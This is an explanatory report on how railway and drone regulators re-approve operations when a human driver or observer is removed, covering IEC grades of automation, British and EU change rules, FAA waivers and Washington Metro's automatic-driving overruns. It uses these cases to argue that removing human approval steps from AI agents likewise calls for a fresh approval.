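# Driverless trains and drones flown beyond sight as precedents for approving AI agents that act without supervision

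## Why taking a person away reopens a safety approval

Railway and aviation regulators weigh evidence about how a vehicle will run before deciding whether to allow it. For most of the history of both industries, that evidence assumed that a person was at the controls or keeping watch. Some railways now run passenger trains without a driver, and drone operators ask to fly where nobody can see the aircraft, so regulators have had to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. The same question arises when users of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, stop approving each action in advance.

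A metro line might open with a driver in every cab, and the safety regulator might accept the operator's evidence on that basis. Years later, the operator might fit automatic signalling, buy new trains, put barriers along the platform edges and propose to run with no staff on board. The Glasgow Subway has made many of these changes. It began in the nineteenth century as a manually driven railway, and its operator's recent upgrade aims to make unattended trains possible, according to *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance on unattended trains from Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road.

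The question also arises on a much smaller scale with a survey drone. A pilot maps a large field at low altitude and cannot see from one edge what the drone is doing at the other. The pilot therefore posts visual observers around the field, who watch the drone or the airspace, so that somebody always has the drone in view. This example comes from *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*, which explains how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges requests to depart from its drone rules. Suppose the FAA permits the survey on those terms, and the next season the pilot wants to replace the observers with a sensor that detects other aircraft.

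### Hazards, mitigations and safety cases

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a passenger who has fallen onto the track or a crop-spraying plane crossing the field at the drone's height. A mitigation is anything that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful. Fences and parachutes are mitigations, and so are people. In a risk analysis, the driver who sees the fallen passenger and brakes is a mitigation, just like the platform barrier that would have prevented the fall.

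FAA evaluators look for an analysis in which the applicant sets out how severe and how likely each hazard's effects are, describes the mitigations, and predicts the risk that remains with all of them in place. They then check the reasoning and data behind each mitigation, whether it is an observer or a piece of equipment.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's present railway regulations replaced the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 (Office of Rail and Road, *A Guide to ROGS*, 2022), but railway operators still present much of the same argument when they apply for safety certificates. Drone operators present a shorter version in the flight description and risk analysis that they send to the FAA. Because a safety case covers only its stated use and setting, a case for driven trains on a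 fenced line does not support running unattended trains on that line, or driven trains on a line with level crossings.

An approval is a decision to accept the evidence for an operation and let it go ahead on stated terms, made by whoever has authority to permit it. A fresh approval is another such decision, based on new evidence. The person or body with that authority need not be a government regulator. When a British metro introduces new or altered trains that bring a significant new safety risk, an independent competent person assesses them. That person may work for the operator but must be separate from the project. The regulator used to approve such trains itself.

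The company that uses an AI agent is often the only authority that approves it. Suppose a company has an agent clean up its customer database and builds in approval steps, where the agent must wait for an employee to allow each deletion. If managers accepted the risk of wrongful deletions because that employee was there, the employee is a mitigation in the same sense as the driver and the observer, and the managers' decision is an approval, even if an informal one.

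### The argument in steps

The case for a fresh approval then runs as follows.

1. An approval covers an operation as its operator described it, and the description includes the people who take part.
2. Some hazards in that operation are acceptable only because of what a person does about them.
3. The operator now proposes to take that person away.
4. The approval therefore no longer gives anyone a reason to accept those hazards, until the operator shows that something else controls them.

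Both regulators tie an approval closely to a description of the operation. Under *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, the Office of Rail and Road must specify the type and extent of the operation in each safety certificate, and must refer to the information on which it based its acceptance. A drone operator who wants to depart from a US rule needs an FAA waiver, which names the rule, sets conditions and lasts for a limited time. The US rules, eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), require the applicant to supply a complete description of the proposed flight, and let the holder depart from them only as far as the FAA specifies.

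The Office of Rail and Road acknowledges that its general safety principles mainly assume a human driver on a railway run by human signallers or controllers. The FAA can be far more specific about the people it relies on. In its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), issued to an operator in Saint Louis for 6 and 7 June 2026, the FAA found that the flights could be safe "because you have established adequate mitigations". The conditions include a parachute for the drone and, for every flight over people, at least one observer. If the observer and the pilot lose voice contact, the flight over people must stop until they restore it, even if the observer is still in position, because the FAA was relying on the warning the observer could give.

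With trains it is harder to identify everything the operator has been relying on. A driver's written duties cover driving, braking and often the doors. The Office of Rail and Road also asks operators to consider what a driver's presence deals with indirectly, such as noticing track defects, infrastructure failures or severe weather, and responding to people's behaviour when no other staff are there. An operator who automates only the written duties could leave some of these hazards with no mitigation, and the old safety case might not show the gap, because nobody had needed to record that the driver was dealing with them.

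The step most open to dispute is the claim that a hazard is acceptable only because of a person. An operator may reply that the person never made any difference, but would need evidence for that.

### What follows, and what does not

The evidence behind the old approval concerned a different operation, so it cannot settle whether the new one is safe. An unattended train may well be safer than a driven one, because removing the driver also removes the driver's mistakes, but nobody has yet shown the new operation to be safe.

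Under British law, a certificate from the Office of Rail and Road certifies that the applicant has provided sufficient evidence about how it manages safety. The applicant has to produce that evidence, just as the FAA expects a drone operator to justify the claim that a flight can be safe. A regulator can therefore reject an unattended line for lack of evidence without believing that its trains would crash.

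Most of the old safety case still holds after the person leaves, including whatever the operator proved about the strength of the tunnels or the drone's battery. British operators who want to change a certified operation therefore send the regulator details of the change and any consequential changes to the information it already holds, rather than starting again. But a train's good stopping distance only helps if something notices the obstacle in time. For unattended trains, the Office of Rail and Road wants obstacle detection, so far as is reasonably practicable, to reach further ahead as the train goes faster and to take account of how well the train brakes. An operator could therefore have to revisit how the brakes and obstacle detection work together, even if the brakes are the same.

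The operator can fill the gap by showing that something else now does what the person did. The FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* gives onboard detect-and-avoid systems (technology and procedures that find other aircraft and keep the drone clear of them) and radar tracking as examples of alternatives to unaided sight. The operator can instead show that the hazard has gone. The FAA accepts this where a drone flies in airspace closed to other aircraft, and full barriers along a metro's platforms partly remove the hazard of passengers falling from the edge. Where a technical system replaces a person on British railways, the Office of Rail and Road expects safety performance at least as good as before.

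### Adding automation beside a person

Much automation is added without removing anyone. A metro might give its drivers a screen that warns of obstacles ahead, or the survey pilot might add an aircraft-detecting sensor while the observers stay at their posts. The driver still watches the track and the observers still watch the sky, so the original reason for accepting the hazard holds. The operator must show that the new equipment does not make the operation less safe.

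That is a lighter burden, but still a real one. The Office of Rail and Road calls for a comprehensive risk assessment from the third of the five grades of automation upward, and at that grade staff on the train still look out for obstacles and people on the line. This is sensible because a warning system can give false alarms or miss things, and a driver who comes to trust it may look up less often. If that happens, the automation has taken over part of the driver's task, and part of the basis for the approval no longer holds, even though the driver is still in the cab and no one has proposed removing a person.

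It seems better, then, to check whether the task is still being done than whether a person is still present. The approval still holds if somebody does the task it relied on as well as before. If nobody does, the approval no longer covers the hazard that the task controlled, whether the person has left or is still at a console.

The same argument applies in full to a railway whose trains can already run without staff. The Docklands Light Railway in London opened in 1987 as a driverless system, and its designers made it capable of running unattended. The Office of Rail and Road nonetheless places it, nominally, at the grade where the train drives itself with staff on board. Taking those staff off would remove people from the operation even if the operator changed no component of the trains.

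### Where the duty to ask again comes from

The argument gives a reason to look again at an approval, but the rail scale of automation does not establish whether anyone has a legal duty to do so. The scale, from the international standard IEC 62267, sorts train operations into grades from 0 to 4 according to which tasks belong to staff and which to the technical system. Because it is only a classification, a change in a line's grade does not itself require anyone to apply for anything.

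Under Britain's 2006 Regulations, the holder of a safety certificate who proposes a substantial change to the type or extent of the operation must apply to have the certificate amended, and may not make the change until the Office of Rail and Road has amended it. The clause doesn't mention drivers or grades of automation, so somebody has to judge whether a change is substantial. Running a passenger line with no staff on its trains would almost certainly count. A parallel clause applies to whoever manages the track and signalling, and also covers changes to the principles on which they operate and maintain them.

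Operators must also review their risk assessments, whether or not the regulator asks them to. They must do so if there is reason to suspect that an assessment is no longer valid, or if the matters it covers have changed significantly, and they must record the assumptions they made. An operator that wrote down "the driver will see a trespasser and stop" has recorded an assumption that fails when the driver is removed. Tramways, and metros limited to 40 kilometers per hour or less along the whole line, need no certificate, but their operators must still assess and review the risks.

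Under the FAA's Part 107 drone rules, by contrast, a pilot who keeps the drone in plain sight can stop using an observer without a new application. The rules require that someone be able to see the drone throughout the flight, but that can be the pilot together with whoever is handling the controls. The provisions on observers apply only if the pilot uses one.

The rules are different once the FAA has written observers into a waiver. The holder of the Saint Louis waiver had to post enough observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around the drone, in addition to the observer for flights over people. Flying without them would have broken the waiver's terms, and the holder would have had to end the flight as soon as it was safe to do so. A holder who rewrites the operations manual in a way that would undo one of the waiver's conditions must apply for an amendment. Flying a different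 model of drone also requires an amendment or a new application, even if every observer stays in place. Removing a person is therefore one of several changes that can require a new decision, depending on the terms of the permission.

Those terms may soon matter less for routine flights, because the FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flight beyond visual line of sight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline. An operator flying under such a rule would have to check the rule itself, instead of an individual waiver, to find out when a crew change requires a new approval.

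## Grades of automation: which tasks pass from staff to the train

An operator needs a list of the driver's tasks to judge what a railway loses when the driver leaves. The rail industry's standard list comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose national committees vote on technical standards. The IEC defines a grade of automation (GoA) by how operations staff and the technical system share responsibility for the basic tasks of running a train. The grade does not measure how modern the equipment is or how safe the line is.

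### The standards behind the scale

Two IEC standards with similar titles use the grades. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), numbered IEC 62290-1, introduces a series on the systems that control and manage trains on urban lines. The series is mainly for transport authorities buying such systems, and it lists the mandatory and optional functions for each grade from GoA1 to GoA4.

IEC 62267, *Railway applications* (2009), sets safety requirements for automated urban lines whose trains run on track that no other traffic uses. The requirements apply only at grades of automation 3 and 4 (GoA3 and GoA4), because they compensate for the absence of a driver or attendant who would otherwise do part of the work.

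The third edition of IEC 62290-1 came out in April 2025, replacing the 2014 edition. The changes were small, such as adding train-washing machines to the outside equipment the system must work with. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, adopted the IEC text unchanged and gave its members until 31 May 2028 to withdraw conflicting national standards. IEC 62267 is still in its first edition, from 2009, which Singapore's standards shop lists as current.

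IEC 62267 leaves much to local judgment. Its list of hazards is a minimum, and IEC considers a specific analysis necessary for every new line. The railway and its safety regulator may agree that some risks are tolerable without a safeguard. When an operator converts an existing line, the regulator decides whether to apply the standard. IEC's *Railway applications* (2011), a companion report, contains the general hazard analysis that IEC used to develop the standard.

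The standard does not normally apply to main-line trains. EUG, a group of European railways that use a common signalling system, adapted the scale for these trains in *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023).

### The task table

The Office of Rail and Road reproduces the table from IEC 62267 in its guidance on unattended trains. It wants operators assessing the risks of a more automated line to use the table to consider how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone carries out each task.

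| Group | Task | GoA0 On-sight | GoA1 Non-automated | GoA2 Semi-automated | GoA3 Driverless | GoA4 Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe movement | Set a safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe movement | Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe movement | Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff (system partly supervises) | System | System | System |
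| Driving | Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Watching the track | Avoid hitting obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Watching the track | Avoid hitting people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Passenger transfer | Control the doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Passenger transfer | Prevent injuries between cars, or between platform and train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
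| Passenger transfer | Make sure it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Operating the train | Put it into or out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Operating the train | Monitor its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Emergencies | Detect faults, fire, smoke and derailment, and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |

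In IEC's key, "Staff" means that operations staff are responsible for a task, though equipment may carry it out, while "System" means that the technical system does the task. For example, door control on a GoA2 metro is a staff task even if sensors stop the doors from closing on a passenger's bag, because a person is still responsible for it.

The Office of Rail and Road's copy of the IEC table differs from the original in one cell. It makes accelerating and braking a staff task at GoA2, whereas the IEC assigns it to the system, as in the table above. The IEC's version must be correct, because its definition of GoA2 describes acceleration and braking as automated. Readers of the British copy could conclude that driving is automated only at grades without a driver.

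Even at the low grades of automation, the system takes over most of the work of preventing collisions between trains. At GoA0 the driver goes slowly enough to stop before any obstacle, and no equipment has to supervise the driving. From GoA1 the signalling sets safe routes and keeps trains apart. It also checks the driver's speed, partly at GoA1 and continuously from GoA2.

At GoA2, accelerating and braking pass from the driver to the system. On main lines, at least, this changes the safety argument less than one might expect. EUG does not class automatic driving equipment as safety-critical, because a separate protection system enforces the speed limit and the point beyond which the train may not go. The equipment can drive the train only where that protection is working. A fault in the equipment could make the train late or the ride uncomfortable, but the protection system should intervene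 before the train broke either limit.

Signalling cannot replace the driver's view of the track in the same way, because it detects trains and would miss a branch across the rails or a passenger who has fallen from the platform. Up to GoA2 the driver is responsible for not hitting either of them, and from GoA3 the system is. The safeguards that IEC describes for this include barriers along the track, enclosed platforms, intruder detectors, and obstacle detectors on the train or beside the line. A "System" entry in the table can therefore refer to a physical barrier as well as a detector.

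Passenger transfer is the only group of tasks in the table that operators can assign to either staff or the system at GoA3. At GoA1 and GoA2, staff are responsible for a safe departure, but they can be on the platform instead of the train. One GoA3 metro might have its attendant check the platform edge and close the doors at every stop, while another might leave both tasks to sensors and have the attendant walk through the carriages.

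Up to GoA3, staff put trains into service and monitor their condition. For unattended trains, the Office of Rail and Road expects the control system to confirm that a train is safe to move before it enters service, with every outside door locked and no emergency alarm or maintenance restriction outstanding. At the end of the line, it expects the operator to check the train thoroughly for remaining passengers before it leaves for a depot or siding.

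At GoA4, handling emergencies is the only task that people may still perform. In the IEC standard's table, control-centre staff may do this with the technical system or instead of it. The standard's written definition of unattended operation omits this exception and makes the system responsible for all functions.

### Driverless trains and unattended trains

At GoA3, the system must take over two tasks that staff perform at GoA2, avoiding obstacles and avoiding people, and it may also take over the three passenger-transfer tasks. Under IEC's definitions, the GoA2 driver is in the front cab, watches the track and stops the train if there is danger. At GoA3, which IEC calls driverless, staff are still on board, but they do not accelerate or brake and are not responsible for watching the track.

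The same employee could watch the track one year and work as an attendant on a driverless train the next. As an attendant, they might be at the back helping someone with a pushchair when a trespasser climbs onto the track ahead. The number of staff on board would be the same in both years, but in the second year no employee would be responsible for spotting the trespasser.

IEC classes GoA0, GoA1 and GoA2 as conventional operation, and its safety requirements for automated lines start at GoA3. IEC 62267 covers hazards under the headings of watching the track, passenger transfer, operating the train and emergencies. It has no heading for setting routes, keeping trains apart, controlling speed or driving, presumably because the system already does those tasks on a GoA2 line.

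At GoA4, which IEC calls unattended, the system takes over the remaining tasks. It has to put trains into and out of service, monitor their condition, and handle emergencies, alone or with the control centre. It also takes on any passenger-transfer tasks that the attendant still had.

At GoA4 the operator also loses the person on board who could take over. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) describes a GoA3 attendant who can take control of the train in an emergency or when equipment has partly failed. If automatic driving fails between stations, a GoA3 train may have someone aboard who can drive it to the next platform. For a GoA4 train, the Office of Rail and Road suggests either a "limp home" setting or evacuating the passengers before moving the train. After the evacuation, a qualified person could drive it from a console on board or by remote control, or a rescue train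 could fetch it.

How much an operator has to prove depends more on which tasks pass to the train than on how many. The two tasks that must pass to it at GoA3 involve detecting things that do not belong to the railway and do not report their position, whereas putting a train into service mostly involves checking the railway's own equipment. Main-line railways have made less progress than metros towards both GoA3 and GoA4. When EUG issued its requirements in December 2023, its members had agreed only on those for GoA1 and GoA2. It included the GoA3 and GoA4 requirements for information only, and was still working on how to automate all of the driver's functions.

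### Grade, capability, permission and staffing

A line's grade does not settle what the equipment could do, what the operator may do or who is on the train today. London's Docklands Light Railway runs with staff on board, although the Office of Rail and Road considers it technically capable of GoA4. Its GoA3 label is only nominal, because the railway is older than the scale.

Even specialists can confuse the grade at which a railway runs with the highest grade its equipment allows. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a paper from the transport consultancy Systra, describes the Docklands railway as "only GoA3" capable. The regulator is in a better position to know, and Systra may have mistaken the railway's present grade for the limit of its equipment.

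Neither a manufacturer's specification nor an IEC grade gives an operator permission to run a service. An operator could own trains fit for GoA4 but have permission only for a service with staff on board.

Staffing, meaning who is actually on the train, can change without changing the grade of automation. If an operator puts staff on the trains of an unattended line for a football crowd, the line is still GoA4 as long as the system keeps every task. A GoA3 train that leaves without its attendant is still GoA3, but nobody is doing the attendant's tasks.

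The Office of Rail and Road distinguishes between a train and how it is running. It refers to "a GOA4 train in UTO (unattended train operation) configuration" and wants controllers to be able to tell when that configuration is active. The Glasgow Subway's upgrade likewise aims for the capability to run unattended. Fitting the equipment does not by itself move any task from staff to the system.

An operator's automation can therefore become more capable for years while all staff stay in place. A safety case that gives only "GoA3" would be little help in judging what would be lost in a later staff cut, because it would not record whether the attendant closes the doors, watches the platform edge or does neither.

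### Three hard cases

Suppose a metro's equipment does every task in the table, but an employee with no part in running the train still rides on it. Definitions differ on whether this is unattended operation. IEC 62267 requires that no operations staff be on board. The IEC standard of 2025 counts people who provide direct service to passengers as operations staff, so a host who only answers questions about connections would keep the train out of GoA4. EUG's criterion is whether anyone on board is competent to operate the train. The host is not, so the train would qualify. The Office of Rail and Road describes an unattended train as one with none of the operator's staff aboard in an official capacity, which would probably exclude the host's train.

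A more useful test is what would change if the employee got off at the next station. If the evacuation plan relies on them to lead passengers along the tunnel, they have a task in the emergencies row, and the train is running at GoA3 whatever their job title. If no plan depends on them, the tasks are divided as they would be at GoA4, even with the employee on board.

The second case is a driver whose only visible task is pressing a start button. This can be ordinary GoA2 operation, because the grade depends on whether the driver still has to watch the track. EUG says the GoA2 driver starts the automatic driving, checks that the track ahead is clear and can take over if something fails. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German programme to digitalise the railways, also leaves responsibility for safety with the driver at GoA2, although the train drives, brakes and stops itself.

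A train's grade of automation depends on who is responsible for each task, so it does not change when that person stops doing the task. If the driver stops looking but the operator has fitted no equipment to take over, the driver is still responsible and the train is still at GoA2. If the operator fits equipment that reliably prevents collisions and relieves the driver of the duty to look, the train is at GoA3. The same person may still sit at the front and press the same button, because staff can still be responsible for a safe start at that grade in the table.

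The third case is a line where the grade of automation changes along its length. A train might run unattended through a closed tunnel and come out onto a stretch with level crossings, where the operator wants a driver watching. EUG expects the same train to use different grades on different parts of a line, and different trains to use different grades on the same stretch. A train can run at the highest grade that both its own equipment and the track's support, and the crew or the trackside system can select a lower one.

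The driver in this example has to be in the cab and looking ahead before the train leaves the tunnel, or neither the system nor a person will be watching for part of the journey. In IEC 62267, a transfer area is the place where a train changes between automated and non-automated running. The Office of Rail and Road expects the operator to manage this change with technical systems, operating rules and suitable infrastructure.

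A train can also change grade without crossing any boundary. If an attendant on a GoA3 or GoA4 train starts to drive, EUG treats the train as GoA2 if automatic driving is still available and as GoA1 if it is not. Equipment for a high grade does not always support the lower ones. An onboard system that meets EUG's requirements for GoA4, but not those for GoA2 or GoA3, can drive automatically only on track equipped for GoA4. A grade therefore describes one train on one stretch of track at one time. "A GoA4 line" is shorthand for a metro where every train normally runs at GoA4.

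### Tasks that no row names

A driver can do useful things that no row of the table covers. For example, a driver who feels an unusual jolt can report it, which may reveal a cracked rail before it causes a derailment. The row on obstacles covers only things in the train's path, and the row on emergencies covers a derailment only once it has happened. A driver can also see floodwater rising beside the line and slow down before it reaches the rails.

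The Office of Rail and Road lists things that a driver's presence deals with indirectly, from track defects to people's behaviour. EUG's main-line table is longer than IEC's and adds tasks such as entering train data, coupling trains and coping with partial failures, but neither table has a row for the state of the track or the weather.

These unlisted tasks disappear at different grades. Watching the track and the weather depends largely on someone sitting at the front, so an operator loses most of that at GoA3. The attendant may feel the jolt but has no duty to look at the rails. The loss may come later for tasks that involve passengers' behaviour. An attendant walking through the carriages is better placed than a driver behind a cab door to calm an argument or notice that somebody is ill, and that help is lost only at GoA4.

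The Office of Rail and Road suggests detection systems on the train, or cameras at safety-critical places, as replacements. It also has more specific expectations for unattended lines. Before restarting unattended running after a stop of more than 24 hours, the operator must send a train along the whole line to check that the track is clear and fit for use. That train cannot be an unattended one carrying passengers. The system must detect slippery rails and alert the controllers. Passengers in every carriage need a two-way voice link to a controller, and the train must raise an alarm if that link fails.

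IEC 62267 also includes safeguards that its table doesn't mention, such as protection against flooding and rules for foreseeable vandalism. IEC warns that a line's design and its physical, social or legal surroundings can create hazards that the standard doesn't list.

An operator therefore has to look for the unlisted tasks on its own line. Drivers' defect reports and radio logs are an obvious place to start, but they will miss actions that prevent an incident. If a driver slows down because children are playing beside a broken fence, the log may show only that the train arrived a minute late.

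## How railways approve trains with fewer staff on board

Even when an operator knows exactly which tasks the train would take over from its staff, it may need someone else's approval to go ahead. Few railway laws single out the removal of a driver. Most use general tests, such as whether a change is substantial or significant. Who applies the test varies from place to place, and sometimes it is the operator itself.

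### Britain: a risk assessment, then a changed certificate

British operators start by assessing the risks, which the Office of Rail and Road expects them to do during planning, under both the 2006 railway regulations and general health and safety at work law. Under the general law, employers should avoid a risk before trying to control it, and protect everyone together before relying on individuals to protect themselves, so a platform barrier ranks above a recorded warning to stand clear.

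If the change is large enough, the new trains then need an independent check and the safety certificate needs amending. Extending a line can require the same steps, and Britain has no separate licence for running trains without a driver.

The regulator's July 2024 guidance describes what an operator of unattended trains should be able to show, and several of its requirements concern when a train may move. A driver who looks along the platform and notices nothing wrong will normally set off, but an unattended train must wait for its control system to confirm that moving is safe. It must do this before entering service, at every platform and after any stop between stations, even if the signalling has already cleared the route. If the confirmation does not arrive within a set time, the operator has to treat the train as failed and begin to recover it.

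People still make some decisions. When an obstacle detector has stopped a train, only an authorised and competent person may let it continue, after recording the suspected cause, how staff resolved it and that it is safe to go on. A driver might make the same judgment in seconds without recording it.

On a line with drivers, the driver of the first train after a closure would see a ladder left on the track. On an unattended line that has stopped for more than 24 hours, the operator must run a train over the whole route before unattended passenger service resumes. If engineers have closed only part of the line for repairs, a train without passengers must first run through that part. The check train may be unattended, but only if it goes slowly enough to stop before hitting anything its detectors find.

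The guidance also bars track staff from routinely working near unattended trains. If safety requires someone to be there, the trains should normally stop running. An operator would therefore have to find other times for maintenance that its staff now do between trains.

### The European Union's test of a significant change

European Union law sets out in more detail how to decide whether a change matters. Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013 covers technical, operational and organisational changes to a railway, so it could apply to taking a person off a train even if the operator altered no equipment. The organisation that wants the change, which the regulation calls the proposer, first decides whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgment to decide whether it is significant, and considers:

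- how serious the credible worst case would be if the new arrangement failed;
- how novel the change is, and how complex;
- whether the proposer could monitor the change once it is in use, and reverse it;
- whether it adds to recent changes that were each too small to count as significant.

The proposer of a change is supposed to consider successive changes together. This matters for staffing because operators often automate in small steps. A railway that automated its doors one year and its platform checks the next might regard each step as minor, and then argue that removing an attendant with little left to do is minor too.

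For a significant change, the proposer lists the hazards and shows that each one is acceptable by at least one of three methods. The proposer can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one that has already proved safe and meet the same safety requirements, or estimate the risk explicitly and compare it with a criterion. An independent assessment body reviews this work and writes a report, and the proposer then declares that it has controlled the hazards.

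If the proposer decides that the change is not significant, it only has to keep documents justifying that decision. The party that would save money by avoiding the full process is therefore the first to judge whether it applies. A regulator can check the documents later, but by then the service may be running.

The regulation does not cover metros, because the EU's rail safety directive leaves them to national law. Most driverless passenger trains run on metros, so the EU's most explicit procedure for judging a change does not apply to the lines where operators most often remove drivers. Britain kept the regulation for its main lines after it left the EU.

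### Washington brings back automatic driving

The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) runs the Metro in the US capital. Its safety regulator is the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia created through a compact that became law in 2017. Metro certifies the safety of its own projects, but the commission picks some for in-depth review, and Metro may not put those into passenger service until the commission concurs. According to the commission's annual report for 2025 (WMSC, 2026), concurrence means that Metro has properly carried out its own certification process. This is narrower than a finding that the new system is safe.

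When the Washington Metro opened in 1976, its trains could drive themselves with a driver in the cab. In 2009 two trains collided near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, and Metro switched to manual driving. Federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart, according to an Associated Press article in Fortune, *'The transit world is where innovation goes to die'* (2026). Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, told the AP that automatic driving had nothing to do with the crash. By his account, Metro stopped automating one task after a failure in another, and its drivers still depended on signalling to keep their trains apart.

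After a train overran Shady Grove station in 1986, Metro lowered its top speed from 75 to 59 miles per hour (from about 120 to 95 kilometers per hour) and relied on a supervision system to enforce the limit. That system was not fail-safe, meaning that a fault in it would not necessarily bring trains to a safe state. In 1996, a driver died at the same station when a train ran into another standing there, and investigators recommended that Metro stop regulating speed in this way. According to WMSC (2025), Metro eventually proposed solving the problem by returning to the original, higher speeds, because the fail-safe protection system enforced them.

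The commission selected automatic driving for in-depth review in August 2022. Metro brought back automatic door opening first, on the Red Line in 2023 and on the other lines in 2024, with drivers still closing the doors. In March 2024, while automatic driving was still prohibited, a driver took an empty train through seven stations in automatic mode. A technician found out only while reviewing data about a different incident, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024).

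The commission concurred for the Red Line on 9 December 2024. WMSC's *Minutes* (2024) for that month show that the arrangement it accepted depended heavily on the driver. Qualified drivers would stay on board. When people were working on the track, a flagger at the station would warn each driver, who would switch to manual and drive past the workers. Metro's rules also let drivers take over whenever they thought manual driving was safer, for instance because of an obstruction, ice or heavy rain.

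### Station overruns

Automatic service began on 15 December 2024, and trains soon started overrunning stations. Metro counts an overrun when a train fails to stop by the marker for an eight-car train and cannot serve the platform. The driver can still see what is happening in a station, but a train that overruns may hit workers or equipment on the track beyond. Passengers may also be unable to get out quickly in an emergency.

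| Period | Trains covered | Overruns |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | Whole system | 144 |
| January to 1 October 2024 | Whole system | 155 |
| 15 December 2024 to late January 2025 | Red Line | 133, of which 119 in automatic mode |
| 15 December 2024 to 15 March 2025 | Red Line, automatic mode only | 199 |
| 15 December 2024 to early April 2025 | Red Line | 217 in automatic mode, 21 in manual |

The last row does not show how many stops each mode made, so it overstates the difference between the two modes if most Red Line trains were running automatically. The comparison with 2023 is more informative. *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (Lukert, 2025) reported that one line had more overruns in under four months than the whole system had in that year. The commission said Metro was heading for about 360 a year in automatic mode.

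Metro's own figures are consistent with these and make the problem look small. WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025) reported that trains had made 1,158,288 automatic stops on the Red Line by 3 June, 99.98 percent of them at the marker. About 230 stops, or one in 5,000, missed it. According to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), Clarke said that Metro took overruns seriously but that they were "not a safety issue", and that no automatic train had passed a red signal.

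Metro's percentage measures how often the equipment works, while the commission was concerned about who might be on the track beyond the platform when it fails. The commission later told Metro that its target of 99 percent stopping accuracy was only a performance baseline, not a safety threshold. This seems right, since a failure rate of one in 5,000 could be trivial at a station with clear track beyond it and serious at one where a maintenance crew is working.

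Some overruns came from the way drivers used the automation. Metro identified two buttons as likely causes, one that stops automatic driving and one that cancels the next station stop. On 31 December it told drivers not to press the cancel button and to press the other only in specified circumstances. Commission inspectors arrived unannounced at a training class on 5 February, and WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) records that the instructors were teaching the new rule. Overruns continued, and Metro decided to disable the cancel button on every train.

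Equipment problems also caused overruns. An antenna adjustment meant to help one series of cars stop accurately had not fully held. Trains kept overrunning at Judiciary Square station for reasons nobody could establish, although Metro suspected electromagnetic interference.

Metro also wanted to extend automatic driving to its other lines. The commission refused on 3 April 2025 because it could not agree that Metro had adequately identified and controlled the overrun hazard. WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for April record the commission's view that automatic driving "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations". The commission let automatic service on the Red Line continue.

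Metro and the commission held a workshop on 28 April, and the commission then set out what it needed to see. WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for May list most of the items: proof that Metro had disabled the cancel button or a schedule for doing so, a schedule for checking the antenna update, readiness to check whether drivers, controllers and track workers were following the rules, and a formal committee to analyse the overruns. Metro replied on 13 May. It also supplied new information showing that key parts of the antenna update would not be lost, so the commission stopped demanding extra protection for track workers.

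The commission concurred with automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, although Metro had not eliminated overruns and had scheduled some of the work but not finished it. WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for June record that Metro had "substantially complied" with the certification requirements and had to keep reporting as automatic service continued. The Green and Yellow lines had 25 overruns by that meeting, compared with 40 on the Red Line in its first ten days. The commission then concurred for the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, and automatic trains were running on every line in June 2025.

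Overruns rose again on those last three lines, so Metro's fixes carried over only in part, despite the improvement on the second group. Metro still needs a final concurrence for the whole system, and the commission expects it to deal with the increase before asking for one. Approving the system line by line limited how many passengers depended on it while its faults were still being found.

Drivers stayed in the cab throughout, but Metro did remove a person in its control centre. Two controllers had shared a desk covering the outer Orange and Silver lines, one setting routes and watching train movements and the other handling the radio. Metro proposed to combine the jobs. The commission's rules can require its agreement to changes in staffing as well as machinery, and it chose this project too for in-depth review. It watched tests by day and night, and checked controllers' training and Metro's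 study of human factors, before concurring on 5 December 2025.

### The plan for a Red Line without drivers

In April 2026 Washington Metro's board endorsed a plan to run the Red Line at GoA4, with computers in full control. WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026) sets aside $913 million over six years. Metro would install new signalling along 32 miles of line and in three rail yards, convert existing and new cars, and install platform doors. Washingtonian's *DC's Metro Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains* (2026) reported that the work would not finish before 2032 and depended on federal money.

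The 2024 concurrence does not support this plan, because much of what it relied on requires a driver. There would be nobody in the cab to receive a flagger's warning or take over on icy rails. Metro would need another way to keep workers and trains apart, perhaps closing track as British guidance suggests, and evidence that the trains stop accurately without a driver to correct them.

Platform doors would reduce the need for a driver to watch the track. Metro recorded 123 trespassing incidents in each of 2024 and 2025, according to WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026). The proposed doors are about 5 feet 7 inches (1.7 meters) high, because taller ones would be heavier and harder to fit into existing stations. They should stop people from falling or wandering onto the track, though a determined person could climb over. They would not help with people or objects on the track between stations,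 which are the driver's responsibility today.

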